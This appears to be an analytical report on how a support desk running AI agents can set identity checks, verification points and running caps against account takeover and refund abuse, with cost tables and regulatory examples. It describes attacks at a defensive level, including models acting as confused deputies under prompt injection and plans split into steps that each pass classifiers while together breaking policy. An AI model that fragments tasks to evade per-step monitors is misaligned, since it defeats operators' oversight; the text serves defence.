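Coverage can also be high while the sets omit every attack. On the example desk, 99.9% of requests are not takeover attempts, so a method that always returned the single label "harmless" would satisfy a 99% guarantee and never warn of a takeover. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related weakness by requiring a separate guarantee for each action the decision maker takes, so that safe decisions elsewhere cannot offset a dangerous one. The desk would then need a limit on the share of takeover attempts among the requests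 it lets through, and that limit would have to be about 0.08% or lower to match the threshold at which a check is worthwhile.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* presents an algorithm that controls errors without assuming calibration or exchangeability. The algorithm adjusts its thresholds as it runs and limits the share of bad answers that the system accepts, apart from an allowance for small samples, even if new queries depend on earlier decisions. To do this, it has to send some apparently safe cases to the strong check at random. The limit weights every mistake equally, so losing a dormant shopping account counts as much as losing a corporate login.

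The theory therefore supports setting scrutiny by the worst remaining class, but it does not specify which classes a desk under attack should remove. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) shows how software can apply the same principle to individual tool calls. If a command has several possible readings, the software applies the most severe verdict, and if the checker fails, the command goes to review. The software reached the right verdict in 96.7% of 630 scenarios, but Yang had already revised its rules and does not present the result as a test on unseen cases, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle new disguises.

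### What the rule costs on the example desk

Suppose the desk can use the facts it has to rule out an account-control action for 92,000 of its 100,000 monthly requests. The other 8,000 could plausibly end in such an action, although only 2,000 do. Checking all 8,000 costs $32,000. If those 8,000 include all 100 takeover attempts, an average of two get past the check and together cost $10,000, for a monthly total of $42,000.

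The set may be incomplete, for example because someone listed a channel as read-only when it can reach the tool that changes email addresses. If 10 of the 100 attempts fall outside the set, all 10 succeed and cost $50,000. Of the 90 that the desk checks, an average of 1.8 get through and cost $9,000. The total rises to $91,000.

| Policy | Strong checks | Takeovers without a check | Takeovers despite a check | Monthly total |
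|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule based on wording | $2,000 | $450,000 | $1,000 | $453,000 |
| Strong check on every request | $400,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $410,000 |
| Worst plausible class, complete set | $32,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $42,000 |
| Worst plausible class, 10 attempts outside | $32,000 | $50,000 | $9,000 | $91,000 |

Each attempt outside the set adds $4,900 in costs, so checking only the set remains cheaper than checking every request with as many as 75 attempts outside it. That margin is comfortable if nobody exploits the oversight, but attackers share what works, as they did with the Instagram flaw. If all 100 attempts moved to the unguarded channel, the desk would lose $500,000 to takeovers and spend $32,000 on checks that caught nobody, which is worse than having no checks.

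The desk can afford to include doubtful requests in the checked set. Adding 1,225 requests costs $4,900, which breaks even if they include one more attempt. The desk spends $24,000 a month checking 6,000 requests that never reach an account-control action, because it has to decide whether to check a request before it knows where the request will lead. Tying the check to the action would avoid much of that expense.

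### Deciding what counts as plausible

A critic with enough imagination can connect almost any request to almost any harm. A question about a delivery, for example, might be groundwork for a takeover. If "plausible" just means "conceivable", every request counts as potentially high-stakes, and the rule requires a strong check on all of them, which would cost $410,000 a month.

Rating whole agents has much the same effect. Under ARC, an agent with full authority to execute transactions scores 3 for that authority, so the whole agent is high-risk. This puts the agent's order lookups in the same tier as its payments. That may be sensible for deciding how closely to audit the agent, but an escalation rule has to rate each request by what it can reach.

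The best reply to the objection is that "plausible" should rest on facts the requester cannot cheaply fake. What counts as cheap depends on the account's value, since an attacker will pay more to imitate the owner of a valuable account. It also depends on whether the attacker can reuse the fake. An internet connection in the right region may cost little even for a single account, and almost nothing per account if the attacker uses it for hundreds.

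| Evidence | Who controls it | Can it rule out a harmful class? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, tone or stated reason | Requester | No |
| "From" address on an email | Requester, who can forge it | No |
| Familiar location | Requester, who can often imitate it | No |
| Control of the mailbox on file | Owner, unless a thief has broken in | Only where the possible loss is small |
| No payment card stored on the account | Operator's records | Yes, for theft through a stored card |
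| No access to the tool that performs the action | Operator's software | Yes, if the software enforces it |

Limits on tools are the strongest evidence because they don't depend on the requester. Hsu and colleagues recommend that, on platforms where staff build their own agents, forbidden classes of action be "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy". If the software on the routine path cannot call the tool that changes an email address, no message sent along that path can change one. A customer who needs the change has to move to another path, where the strong check applies. The delivery question can then stay on the routine path, whatever the sender plans to ask next.

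*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that detection and recovery are not enough when a harm is irreversible and larger than an institution is willing to bear. It recommends either denying the agent permission altogether or routing the action through a separate path that involves no agent and has its own authorisation.

Such facts can go out of date. A new tool, a wider credential or a link to another agent may make plausible a class that the operator had rightly excluded. For this reason, Hsu and colleagues have their record lapse after a material change. A desk could likewise suspend its exclusions after such a change until someone confirms them again.

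### The burden on reviewers and honest customers

Even a well-chosen set may create more work than the staff can do. If each strong check took a person five minutes, 8,000 checks a month would take about 670 hours, or roughly four full-time employees. Checking all 100,000 requests would take more than 50 employees. A desk with two reviewers would have to automate part of the check or shrink the set, since overloaded reviewers may start approving requests out of habit.

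The operator can safely shrink the set by removing tools from the routine path or making actions less harmful. In the system that Eisenach and colleagues describe, an agent that proposes a risky action first discusses it with a reviewing model, and the request goes to a person only if the two don't find a safer way to do the same work. A support desk could similarly offer to resend a reset link to the registered address before anyone considers adding a new one. Raising the threshold for suspicion because the queue is long would be a mistake, since it would bring back the probability estimate that attackers can manipulate.

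Honest customers bear most of the inconvenience. Of the 8,000 requests the desk checks, 7,900 are legitimate, so the false alarm rate is about 7.9%, compared with 0.5% for the rule based on wording. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example of how defences against gaming burden qualified people. If nobody cheated, the right pass mark would be 50. To keep out people who inflate their scores, the classifier uses a pass mark of 52, so people who honestly scored 50 or 51 have to pay to raise their scores.

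The extra checks can be worthwhile on average. Compared with the wording rule, setting scrutiny by the worst plausible class checks 7,410 more honest requests and saves $411,000, or about $55 per extra check. If 10 attempts fall outside the set, the saving is still about $49 per extra check. The wording rule would be the better choice only if the desk valued a customer's lost time and annoyance at more than the saving per extra check.

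But an average hides large differences between customers. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) models a setting in which some groups find it harder than others to make the same improvement in their features, and the same can be true of proving identity. A customer with a current phone and a passport may pass in a minute, while someone who has lost a phone or has no suitable document may not pass at all. The desk can reduce the harm by accepting several forms of proof, but each has to be hard enough to fake, because a thief will choose the weakest.

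## Verifying every sensitive action, however harmless it looks

Stake-independent verification is a check that runs every time someone attempts a given action, however harmless the request looks. The example desk can save the $24,000 a month it spends on unnecessary checks by waiting to verify until someone attempts an account-control action. The desk may still use an escalation rule to decide which customers should talk to a person, but the rule no longer controls whether the check runs.

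For this to work, the check has to sit in the software that carries out the action. Suppose that on the example desk only one program, the account service, can alter a customer's email address, password or second factor. A change then takes four steps:

1. The chatbot, phone agent or app sends the account service the proposed change, with proof that the owner asked for it.
2. The account service confirms that the proof is recent, belongs to this account and covers this change.
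3. If the proof is missing or wrong, or the software that examines it has failed, the account service refuses.
4. Otherwise it makes the change, records what it compared and notifies the owner at the old contact details.

Because no other program can write to these records, a wrong classification earlier in the conversation can't switch the check off.

### Complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight rules for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object for authority, during recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. Instagram's recovery process broke this rule. Meta found that one code path did not compare email addresses.

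Saltzer and Schroeder are also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A customer who logged in this morning may have since left their laptop open on a train. An account-control action therefore needs fresh proof of identity, even during a valid session.

Another of their rules, fail-safe defaults, explains why step 3 ends in a refusal. If a system lists what it permits, a mistake usually blocks someone who should get through, and that person complains. An escalation rule that picks out suspicious requests works like a list of what is forbidden, where a mistake lets someone through and may go unnoticed.

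They also show why a short list of protected actions may not be enough. They point out that finding out whether a user can read a file means asking whether the user can change its permissions, then whether the user can change who sets those permissions, and so on. Accounts have similar layers. If the desk guards the email address but lets anyone add a recovery phone number, an attacker can use that number to get to the email address. The same check should cover recovery addresses and the addresses where the desk sends warnings.

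### The confused deputy

Hardy named the confused deputy problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using a story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the company's billing records were stored. One customer named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

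The compiler had permission to write to that file and the customer didn't, but the compiler had no way to indicate whose permission it was using for each task. Hardy considers having the compiler reject a list of sensitive file names, but someone would have to update the list for each new sensitive file, and some users might have a legitimate reason to write to those files. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became unsafe later, when someone gave the compiler the additional permission. A support chatbot can likewise become unsafe the day it gets access to a password reset tool, even if the chatbot itself hasn't changed.

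Hardy's solution is a capability, a token that identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, and a customer without a capability for the billing file could not send output there. On the example desk, an identity service could issue a token after the owner passes the strong check. The token would work for one account and one type of change, and expire within minutes. The chatbot would pass the account service this token instead of an account name typed by the customer. Someone who named a stranger's account would have no token for it, and the chatbot would have no authority of its own to change it.

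Current guidance for AI systems makes the same recommendation. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the security non-profit OWASP, recommends complete mediation, with authorization handled by the systems that receive a model's requests instead of by the model. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* tells app makers to have backend services double-check every request that a model triggers. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, goes further and suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", because the technology does not separate instructions from data. If that is right, better training may make the model harder to fool, but it can't justify giving the model authority over every account.

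Surapani and colleagues apply complete mediation to each tool call, including those that only read data. A support desk could follow this advice without running its $4 check on every order lookup. A cheap test that the order belongs to the logged-in customer would be enough.

### Coverage and strictness on the example desk

Checking all 2,000 account-control actions costs 2,000 × $4 = $8,000 a month. On average, two of the 100 takeover attempts get past the check and together cost another $10,000, for a total of $18,000. Checking all 100,000 requests raises the total to $410,000, because the other 98,000 checks cost $392,000 and prevent no takeovers.

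Now suppose the developers forgot a code path, such as an old version of the app that writes directly to the account records, and 90 of the 100 thieves use it. Those 90 takeovers cost $450,000. The desk spends $7,640 checking the other 1,910 actions, and an average of 0.2 takeovers succeed despite the check, adding $1,000. The total is about $459,000, more than the total under the rule based on wording.

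| Policy | Strong checks | Takeovers without a check | Takeovers despite a check | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every request | $400,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $410,000 |
| Worst plausible class, complete set | $32,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $42,000 |
| Strong check on every account-control action | $8,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $18,000 |
| Same check, 90 attempts use a forgotten path | $7,640 | $450,000 | $1,000 | $458,640 |
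| Weaker check on every account-control action | $8,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $108,000 |

The weaker check in the last row also costs $4 but stops only 80% of attempts. Using it everywhere still costs less than a quarter as much as using the strong check with a gap. A perfect check would save the desk at most $10,000 a month, and two or three thieves on an unguarded path would cancel that saving. An operator with a limited budget should therefore look for unguarded paths before buying a stricter check.

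Such gaps are hard to find by watching ordinary traffic. Saltzer and Schroeder note that normal users seldom try improper access paths, so these paths may go unnoticed. They advise keeping protection mechanisms small enough for someone to inspect line by line. One account service is easier to inspect than a separate check in every app.

Each month, the desk can also compare the number of changes to account records in the database with the number of checks that ended in approval. With the forgotten path, there would be about 90 more changes than approvals. The comparison works only if the database records every change independently of the software that requested it.

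### What can prove ownership

A passkey is a cryptographic key, usually stored on a phone or computer, that works only with the genuine site. It gives the desk strong proof because the owner has no code to read out to a caller or type into a fake page. But some passkeys sync between devices, so the key can leave the device that created it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US federal services, rule out exportable keys at the highest of three levels of assurance. For most shopping accounts, the convenience of syncing probably outweighs this risk.

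The guidelines also require anyone adding a new passkey or other login method to first log in at the highest level the account supports or the highest level at which the new method will be used, whichever is lower. Otherwise a thief with only a password could add a second factor and use it from then on. The same rule covers replacing a forgotten password if the owner can still log in another way, so many "lost password" requests need no recovery procedure.

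A code sent to an address already on file shows that the person can read messages there. NIST requires the code to have at least six random digits and to expire within 10 minutes if sent by text or voice call, 24 hours if sent by email, and 21 days if sent by post within the contiguous United States. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so a thief who gets ten guesses has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it, but unlimited guesses would make the code useless. A service must also confirm a new recovery address with a code before relying on it. The person adding the address must separately prove that they own the account, because the code doesn't show that.

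Calling back on a known number is a similarly strong check and also depends on old records. The desk must take the number from its own files and place the call itself, since an incoming call or a number supplied in the chat proves little. A SIM swap can undermine this check. In a SIM swap, a fraudster gets the phone company to transfer a victim's number to the fraudster's own SIM card, the chip that identifies a phone to the network. The fraudster then receives the victim's calls and text codes.

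In *Protecting Consumers from SIM-Swap and Port-Out Fraud* (2023), the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, required carriers to authenticate customers before any SIM change. It rejected readily available biographical facts, account information, recent payments and call records as proof of identity. An industry group asked for an exception for travellers who had forgotten their PIN. The FCC refused, calling it a significant loophole, and suggested email or other backup methods. By that standard, the staff in the Clorox case would still have had only weak proof if they had asked for an employee number or a manager's name.

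Giving callers several ways to pass a check can weaken it. The FCC cites Princeton researchers who found that some carriers approved a SIM change after one correct answer, even when the caller had already failed many other challenges. If a thief has a 2% chance of passing each of five independent challenges and needs to pass only one, the chance of getting through is almost 10%. The desk should count failures across the whole attempt, including those in other channels. Honest customers also forget things, though, so they need a way to continue.

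### The status of the US rules on SIM changes

Carriers do not yet have to follow the new SIM rules. tlp.law's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024) reports that the FCC tied compliance to approval by the Office of Management and Budget and told carriers to expect this in late November 2024 at the earliest. As of June 2026, the eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, still listed compliance as not required, and its paragraphs on notices and account locks were blank. A company that relies on text codes should not assume every carrier has the 2023 protections.

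An older rule requires phone carriers to notify a customer immediately when someone changes the account's password or address of record. Carriers may not send the notice to the new details or reveal those details in it.

### When notices and waiting periods help

A notice takes almost no effort to send, but it has to reach the owner through a channel the thief doesn't control. The FCC's order requires carriers to send it before they change the SIM, because a text sent afterwards would go to the thief's phone. NIST requires services to support at least two notification addresses and to send the notice to all of them except postal ones. If the only other address is the one that received the recovery code, the service must also mail the notice, since whoever stole the code could delete the warning. The notice must tell the owner how to object.

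AT&T asked the FCC to require notices only for transactions with a high risk of fraud. It argued that it "very often can determine at the outset that a request is legitimate" and that customers would learn to ignore constant warnings. The FCC replied that people don't change SIMs often enough to start ignoring the notices. AT&T's objection about constant warnings would be stronger for something customers do every day, but few people change the email address on an account more than once a year.

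Sometimes the old contact details belong to someone who shouldn't be notified. When survivors of domestic abuse separate their phone line from a shared account, US rules exempt the change from the usual notice, because an automatic message to the account holder could warn the abuser. A desk that serves families or couples needs a similar exception, with its own proof of eligibility, or thieves will claim to qualify.

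A waiting period gives the owner time to act on the notice. The FCC considered a 24-hour delay for SIM changes and decided against requiring one, mainly because a customer with a broken phone might be unable to call for help for a day. It still allows carriers to impose a delay when they judge it necessary to prevent fraud.

Suppose half of the owners at the example desk see the notice and object in time. If the desk adds a delay after the strong check, it stops one of the two remaining takeovers and saves $5,000 a month. That is $2.63 for each of the 1,900 honest customers, a small benefit for a day's wait. If the delay were the only protection, it would stop 50 takeovers and save $250,000, or about $132 per honest customer. The desk should therefore reserve the delay for people who can't pass the strong check and for changes that nobody can reverse.

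Owners who expect to be targets can accept more inconvenience in advance. The FCC's order requires carriers to offer every customer a free lock that blocks SIM changes until the customer removes it. The protection depends on how hard the lock is for someone else to remove, so removing it should require at least as much proof as changing the SIM.

### Owners who have lost every credential

The calculations so far leave out owners who fail the check. Suppose 3% of the desk's 1,900 honest customers, or 57 a month, can't pass, and losing an account costs an owner $5,000 whether a thief takes it or the desk refuses to return it. The lockouts then cost $285,000, almost 16 times the $18,000 in the table, and are a larger problem than the one the check solves.

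NIST recognises four ways to recover an account. The owner can use a recovery code saved when the account was opened, a code sent to an address on file, or a code sent to a trusted friend or relative whom the owner named earlier. The remaining way is to repeat identity proofing, the process of establishing a person's real-world identity with documents or biometric data. What NIST requires depends on the account:

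| Account | Required for recovery |
|---|---|
| One factor, identity never proofed | One recovery code, by any of the three methods |
| Two factors | Two codes by different methods, or one code and one remaining login factor, or repeated proofing if the service proofed the owner before |
| Highest level, with identity proofed in person | A biometric match with the sample taken in person |

A passport doesn't help someone recover an account if they never proved their identity to the service, because the service has no verified identity to compare it with. If they also have no saved code, no access to any address on file and no recovery contact, they cannot recover the account under NIST's rules. Companies may set their own rules, but they lack the same evidence.

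Services can therefore help owners most before the loss. NIST advises services to encourage owners to set up at least two separate ways to log in, and requires services that send recovery codes to let owners register at least two addresses. It also recommends yearly reminders to review recovery contacts. A saved recovery code must contain at least 64 random bits, enough to make guessing it impractical, and the service must replace it after use. Owners have to keep the code somewhere other than the phone they might lose.

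The desk could offer people who didn't prepare a slower path that combines old account records, notices to every address on file and a waiting period. This path can be worth having even if it is weaker than the strong check. Suppose it restores all 57 accounts but stops only 90% of thieves. If all 100 thieves switch to it, takeovers cost $50,000 instead of $10,000, but the desk avoids $285,000 in lockouts. Leaving aside staff costs, attempts would have to rise to about 590 a month before removing the path would save money. Attempts might well rise, because an easier path attracts more thieves. The desk should therefore track attempts on this path separately and limit how many recoveries it completes each day.

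### Checking only when the risk looks high

Step-up authentication requires more proof of identity only when something about a request or session looks risky. NIST lists signals that a service may monitor during a session, including typing rhythm, location, device details and the pace of activity. If these signals suggest fraud, the service should ask the user to log in again, end the session or alert its staff. This can catch a thief who takes over a session after the owner has logged in.

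Skipping the check on an account-control action because a signal looks reassuring can lose far more money than it saves. Suppose the example desk's signals flag 300 of the 2,000 actions, including 60 of the 100 takeover attempts. Skipping the other 1,700 checks saves $6,800, but the 40 unflagged attempts all succeed and cost $200,000. The monthly total rises from $18,000 to $207,200. Each unchecked attempt adds about $4,900, so skipping those checks loses money if even two attempts go unflagged. No set of signals is likely to be that reliable, especially once thieves learn to imitate an owner's location or device.

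Step-up authentication makes more sense where checks are burdensome, attacks are rare or a mistake does little harm. The FCC lets carriers vary their methods with the likelihood of fraud but requires secure authentication and a notice for every SIM change. The desk can do the same by always running the strong check and adding a delay or a second proof when risk signals appear.

The case for checking only suspicious requests easily becomes circular, as an exchange in the FCC's proceedings shows. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, wanted the FCC to require carriers to have procedures for failed login attempts only when they had reason to suspect fraud. The FCC answered that a carrier without procedures would have no way to form that suspicion.

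### Victims who complete the check themselves

A check when an action is requested can establish who is asking, but the owner may be acting on a fraudster's instructions. EU law has required this kind of check, called strong authentication, for many electronic payments since 2020, with exemptions for some that look low-risk. The EU's banking regulator and the European Central Bank report that there was generally less fraud in authenticated payments, especially card payments (EBA, 2025). Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not apply. Foreign payments differ in other ways too, so authentication may not explain the whole gap.

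Total payment fraud nevertheless rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. Losses on credit transfers, where the payer sends money directly from an account, were €2.2 billion. Customers bore about 85% of that, or nearly €1.9 billion, mainly because fraudsters had tricked them into starting the payments. A passkey would not have prevented such a loss, since the rightful owner would have used it to approve the payment.

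Account-control actions have the same weakness. If 20 of the 100 thieves targeting the desk persuade account owners to complete the strong check for them, those 20 takeovers cost $100,000 and raise the monthly total to $116,000. A stricter identity check barely reduces that total, and NIST concedes that authentication can do almost nothing when an owner deliberately helps an attacker.

The desk needs evidence about the purpose of the action as well as the person's identity. When it sends a code, it can state in the same message exactly what the code will do, such as change the email address on the account, so that an owner who expected a refund has a chance to stop. For a large payment to a new recipient, a delay gives the payer time to talk to someone other than the fraudster. Either measure can fail, because a fraudster who stays on the phone can explain away the warning and tell the victim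 to wait.

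## Counting small requests together

A check tied to sensitive actions misses actions too small to count as sensitive. Many support desks would let an AI agent pay a $95 refund without asking anyone, but 40 such refunds cost $3,800. If an escalation rule is applied to each request separately, each approval is reasonable on its own, and no refund is large enough to trigger a review.

The desk closes this gap by keeping a running total of what it has granted and escalating any request that would take the total over a cap. An attacker who splits a large request into smaller ones still reaches the same total.

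### Forty refunds of $95

Suppose the example desk lets its agent pay refunds of up to $100 without approval. If someone asks for 40 refunds of $95 on one account and is entitled to none of them, the desk pays $3,800.

Suppose the desk adds a running cap of $300 per account. The first three refunds come to $285 and go through. The fourth would bring the total to $380, so it goes to a person. If that person refuses it and every later one, the loss is $285.

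If L is the limit per request, an attacker can take up to n × L with n requests. With a running cap of T per account, an attacker with k accounts can take at most k × T before a person gets involved, however many requests they make. The cap therefore deters attackers only if each extra account costs them more than T.

How the software counts refunds affects how much an attacker can take. If the desk compares only earlier refunds with the $300 cap, the fourth refund passes because the first three total $285, and the loss rises to $380. The desk also has to add each refund to the total before paying it. Otherwise, if all 40 requests arrive at once, the software may read a total of zero for every one. Chat, phone and app need to share one total, or the attacker gets a separate allowance in each.

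The person reviewing the fourth refund should see the first three, since a $95 refund looks unremarkable by itself. The reviewer also needs evidence about the purchase, such as whether the customer returned the goods. Proof of identity may not help, because the account's real owner can also make false claims.

### Europe's limits on payments without authentication

The EU has used running totals for years to limit payments that skip strong customer authentication. This check requires at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the payer knows, has or is, such as a fingerprint for the last. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the technical standards. For online payments, the check must produce a code that works only for the stated amount and payee, so a thief can't reuse it for a different payment.

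The standards let payment providers skip the check in several situations:

| Exemption | Limit per payment | Running limit since the last authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Contactless payment in a shop | €50 | €150 or five payments in a row, per card or other payment instrument |
| Small online payment | €30 | €100 or five payments in a row, per payer |
| Payee on the payer's trusted list | None | None |
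| Later payments in a series with the same amount and payee | None | None |
| Online payment that the provider's risk analysis rates as low-risk | Up to €500 | None per payer, but the provider must keep its fraud rate low |

For the first two exemptions, a provider has to apply only one of the two running limits, and the choice affects how much a thief can take. Read literally, the €150 limit covers only previous payments, so a thief could spend €150 and then make one more payment of €50, for a total of €200. The five-payment limit would allow five payments of €50, or €250.

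The limits reset when the payer passes the check, so a thief gains nothing by waiting for a new day or month. Payments to a trusted payee have no running limit, but the payer must authenticate to add the payee to the trusted list. The protection for those payments then depends on that one decision, much as a desk's protection depends on who may change the contact details.

The exemption for risk analysis depends on the provider's fraud rate, measured as a share of the value paid over a rolling 90 days. A provider may use the exemption for online card payments of up to €100 if its rate is at most 0.13%, up to €250 if it is at most 0.06%, and up to €500 if it is at most 0.01%. For credit transfers, the limits for the same amounts are stricter, at 0.015%, 0.01% and 0.005%. The provider must tell the authorities as soon as its rate exceeds a limit, and it loses the exemption for that range of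 amounts if the rate stays above the limit for two consecutive quarters.

This fraud rate includes authenticated payments, so it can be low even when fraud among exempt payments is high. Suppose a provider authenticates 80% of its online card payments by value, with a fraud rate of 0.04%, and exempts the other 20%, with a fraud rate of 0.13%. The combined rate is 0.8 × 0.04% + 0.2 × 0.13% = 0.058%, just under the limit for payments of up to €250. The standards also require providers to record fraud separately for each exemption, and an operator of an AI system should do the same for each route that avoids its strong check.

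Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough EU legislators agree payments regulation reforms* reports that a new Payment Services Regulation will replace part of the current regime. According to Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, the Council, which represents EU governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026, but on 2 November the regulation was not yet law and still needed Parliament's vote. Freshfields, a law firm, says the new rules expressly require strong authentication for changes to spending limits and contact details. A spending cap needs this protection because an attacker who can raise it doesn't need to split a large request into small ones.

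### Fraud rates with and without authentication

The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* put fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Credit transfers accounted for €2.5 billion and card payments for €1.3 billion, but about 17.1 million of the 19.6 million fraudulent transactions were card payments. The average fraudulent card payment was €76, compared with €2,155 for a fraudulent transfer. The EBA and ECB suggest that card fraudsters may be taking advantage of small payments that need no authentication.

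Within the European Economic Area, the fraud rate for card payments without authentication was twice the rate for those with it. When the shop's payment provider was outside the area, the rate without authentication was three times the rate with it by value, and four times by number of payments. Electronic money, such as prepaid balances, also had less fraud with authentication in 2024. But authenticated credit transfers had more fraud than exempt ones.

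Card fraud also varied widely between exemptions. These are the rates for the second half of 2024, as a share of the value paid:

| Card payment without authentication | Fraud rate |
|---|---|
| Contactless, in a shop | About 0.00% |
| Online, trusted payee | 0.02% |
| Online, low-risk according to risk analysis | 0.08% |
| Online, low-value | 0.11% |
| Online, recurring | 0.13% |

The fraud rate for all card payments in 2024 was 0.033%. Low-value online payments had more than three times that rate and contactless payments had almost no fraud, even though both have running limits. A likely reason is that a contactless thief usually needs the physical card or phone, while an online thief can use card numbers stolen in bulk. The online limit applies to each payer, so it restricts each victim's losses but does little to restrict the thief's total. A thief with 1,000 stolen card numbers from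 different payers could take €30 from each, or €30,000 in total, without reaching anyone's running limit.

The trusted-payee exemption had the lowest rate of the online card exemptions in the table, but its rate for credit transfers was about 0.004%, four times the average for all transfers. An operator shouldn't assume an exemption that works for one type of request will work for another. The card rate is also unstable, having fallen from 0.19% in the second half of 2022.

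The data have gaps. Providers reported 26% of unauthenticated online card payments as outside the scope of the authentication rules. The EBA and ECB consider that share high and want to know whether providers are applying the rules correctly.

### Why authenticated transfers can show more fraud

The higher fraud rate for authenticated transfers is a selection effect, because authenticated and exempt transfers differ before anyone applies the check. Providers tend to authenticate larger and riskier transfers. Many exempt transfers go between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems, which give thieves fewer opportunities. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean that authentication causes fraud or fails to stop it.

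Suppose a bank handles 100,000 transfers and authenticates the riskiest 10,000. Of those, 100 are fraud attempts, and authentication stops 80. The other 90,000 include nine fraud attempts, and all nine succeed.

| Group | Transfers | Attempts | Successful frauds | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated | 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Exempt | 90,000 | 9 | 9 | 0.01% |

The fraud rate is 20 times as high in the authenticated group, even though authentication stopped 80 of the 109 attempts. A manager who dropped the check because of these rates would raise successful frauds from 29 to 109.

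Payments that victims authorise to fraudsters add to the difference, since they pass authentication and still count as fraud. The EBA and ECB also think fraudsters may prefer to target authenticated transfers rather than try to get around authentication.

Selection also affects the card figures, but the direction is harder to determine. If providers exempt card payments that look safe, the twofold gap understates the benefit of authentication. However, the exempt group also has its own mix of shop and online payments, which carry very different risks. A support desk would have to compare similar requests with and without its own check to measure the check's effect, because comparing escalated requests with routine ones would mostly show how the rule sorted them.

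### The US law against structuring

US law applies the same idea to cash. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If a bank knows that several transactions on one business day are by or for the same person, it must add them together. Section 5324 of Title 31 of the United States Code also makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report. Lawyers call this structuring, and it can be a crime even if the person earned the money legally.

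The bank must add up a customer's transactions whatever the motive, although the crime depends on motive. A support desk is better off following the bank's rule. It can send the fourth refund for approval without deciding whether the customer chose $95 to stay under the limit. An honest customer may have bought several items at that price. A running total works for both $95 and $60 refunds, whereas a rule that flagged refunds just below $100 would catch that customer and miss an attacker who asked for $60 at a time.

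Someone can get around the one-day period by making deposits on different days. Structuring deposits this way is a crime, but a desk can't prosecute anyone, so it needs a longer period. If its $300 cap restarted every day, an attacker could take $285 a day, or $8,550 in 30 days. If the cap restarted on the first of each month, an attacker could take $570 in two days, with $285 on the last day of one month and $285 on the first day of the next. A rolling 30-day total prevents both.

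The desk could also follow the European standards and restart the total only after someone approves a refund. An attacker could then never take more than $300 from an account without review. An honest customer who asks for a $60 refund every two months would need approval for every sixth refund, about once a year. At $4 per review, that adds about 67 cents per refund.

### What to total over

The running total can cover an account, a payee, a device or a single session. In refunds, the payee is the card or bank account that receives the money. Suppose the attacker starts a new session for each of the 40 refunds but always uses the same device. With a $300 cap on each total, the desk loses these amounts:

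| Total kept for each | One account | 40 accounts, one payee | 40 accounts, 40 payees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | $3,800 | $3,800 | $3,800 |
| Account | $285 | $3,800 | $3,800 |
| Payee | $285 | $285 | $3,800 |
| Device | $285 | $285 | $285 |

The device total looks best only because the attacker in this example never changes device. Software usually recognises a device from information the device sends, which an attacker may be able to alter. A payee is harder to fake because the money has to arrive somewhere the attacker can reach. Attackers can still recruit other people to receive the money, but each recruit costs money and may keep the refund.

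The desk could apply the same reasoning to account-control actions by counting how many accounts register the same new email address. One person may have two or three accounts, but 20 accounts that switch to the same mailbox in a week deserve a review even if each change passed its own check. This count would not catch a thief who created a new mailbox for every account.

Wider totals catch more attacks but stop more honest customers, because unrelated people share them. Suppose each honest customer asks for an average of half a refund a month, always for $60. Five refunds reach the $300 cap exactly, so the sixth needs approval. If customers ask independently and at random, the chance of exactly n refunds in a month is

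e^(−m) × m^n / n!,

where m is the average number for everyone who shares the total. This is the Poisson distribution, and it gives these false alarm rates:

| Honest customers sharing a total | Average refunds a month | Share of honest refunds sent for approval |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 0.003% |
| Two, such as a couple with one card | 1 | 0.07% |
| Ten, such as users of a library computer | 5 | 18% |

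Real customers are less regular. Some shop far more than others, and a faulty product can prompt many refund requests in the same week, so an account total would cause more false alarms than the first row suggests. A session total would cause very few, since hardly anyone asks for six refunds in one conversation. But an attacker can avoid it by starting a new conversation.

The desk can give each total its own cap. Raising the device cap to $600 cuts the false alarm rate at the library from 18% to about 0.4%, but an attacker on one device could then take $570 instead of $285. The desk can keep the $300 cap for accounts and payees, where few people share a total, and escalate any refund that would push a total over its cap.

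Keeping totals also reduces customers' privacy, because the desk must store links between customers, devices and payees. The desk can limit this by deleting the links once they are too old to affect any total.

### Agent plans whose steps each look harmless

Money is easy to total because every refund adds to the same sum, but other harms come from combining different actions. For example, an AI agent may be allowed to read customer records and to publish charts on an outside service, but publishing the records on that service could break company policy.

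*Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a paper by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues at a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, tested this problem in 14 invented business scenarios across finance, information security and human resources. In each one, a user with ordinary access made a single routine-sounding request. A language model split it into a three-step plan, and classifiers examined each step separately. Every step passed, but the researchers counted ten of the 14 plans (71%) as violations of company policy.

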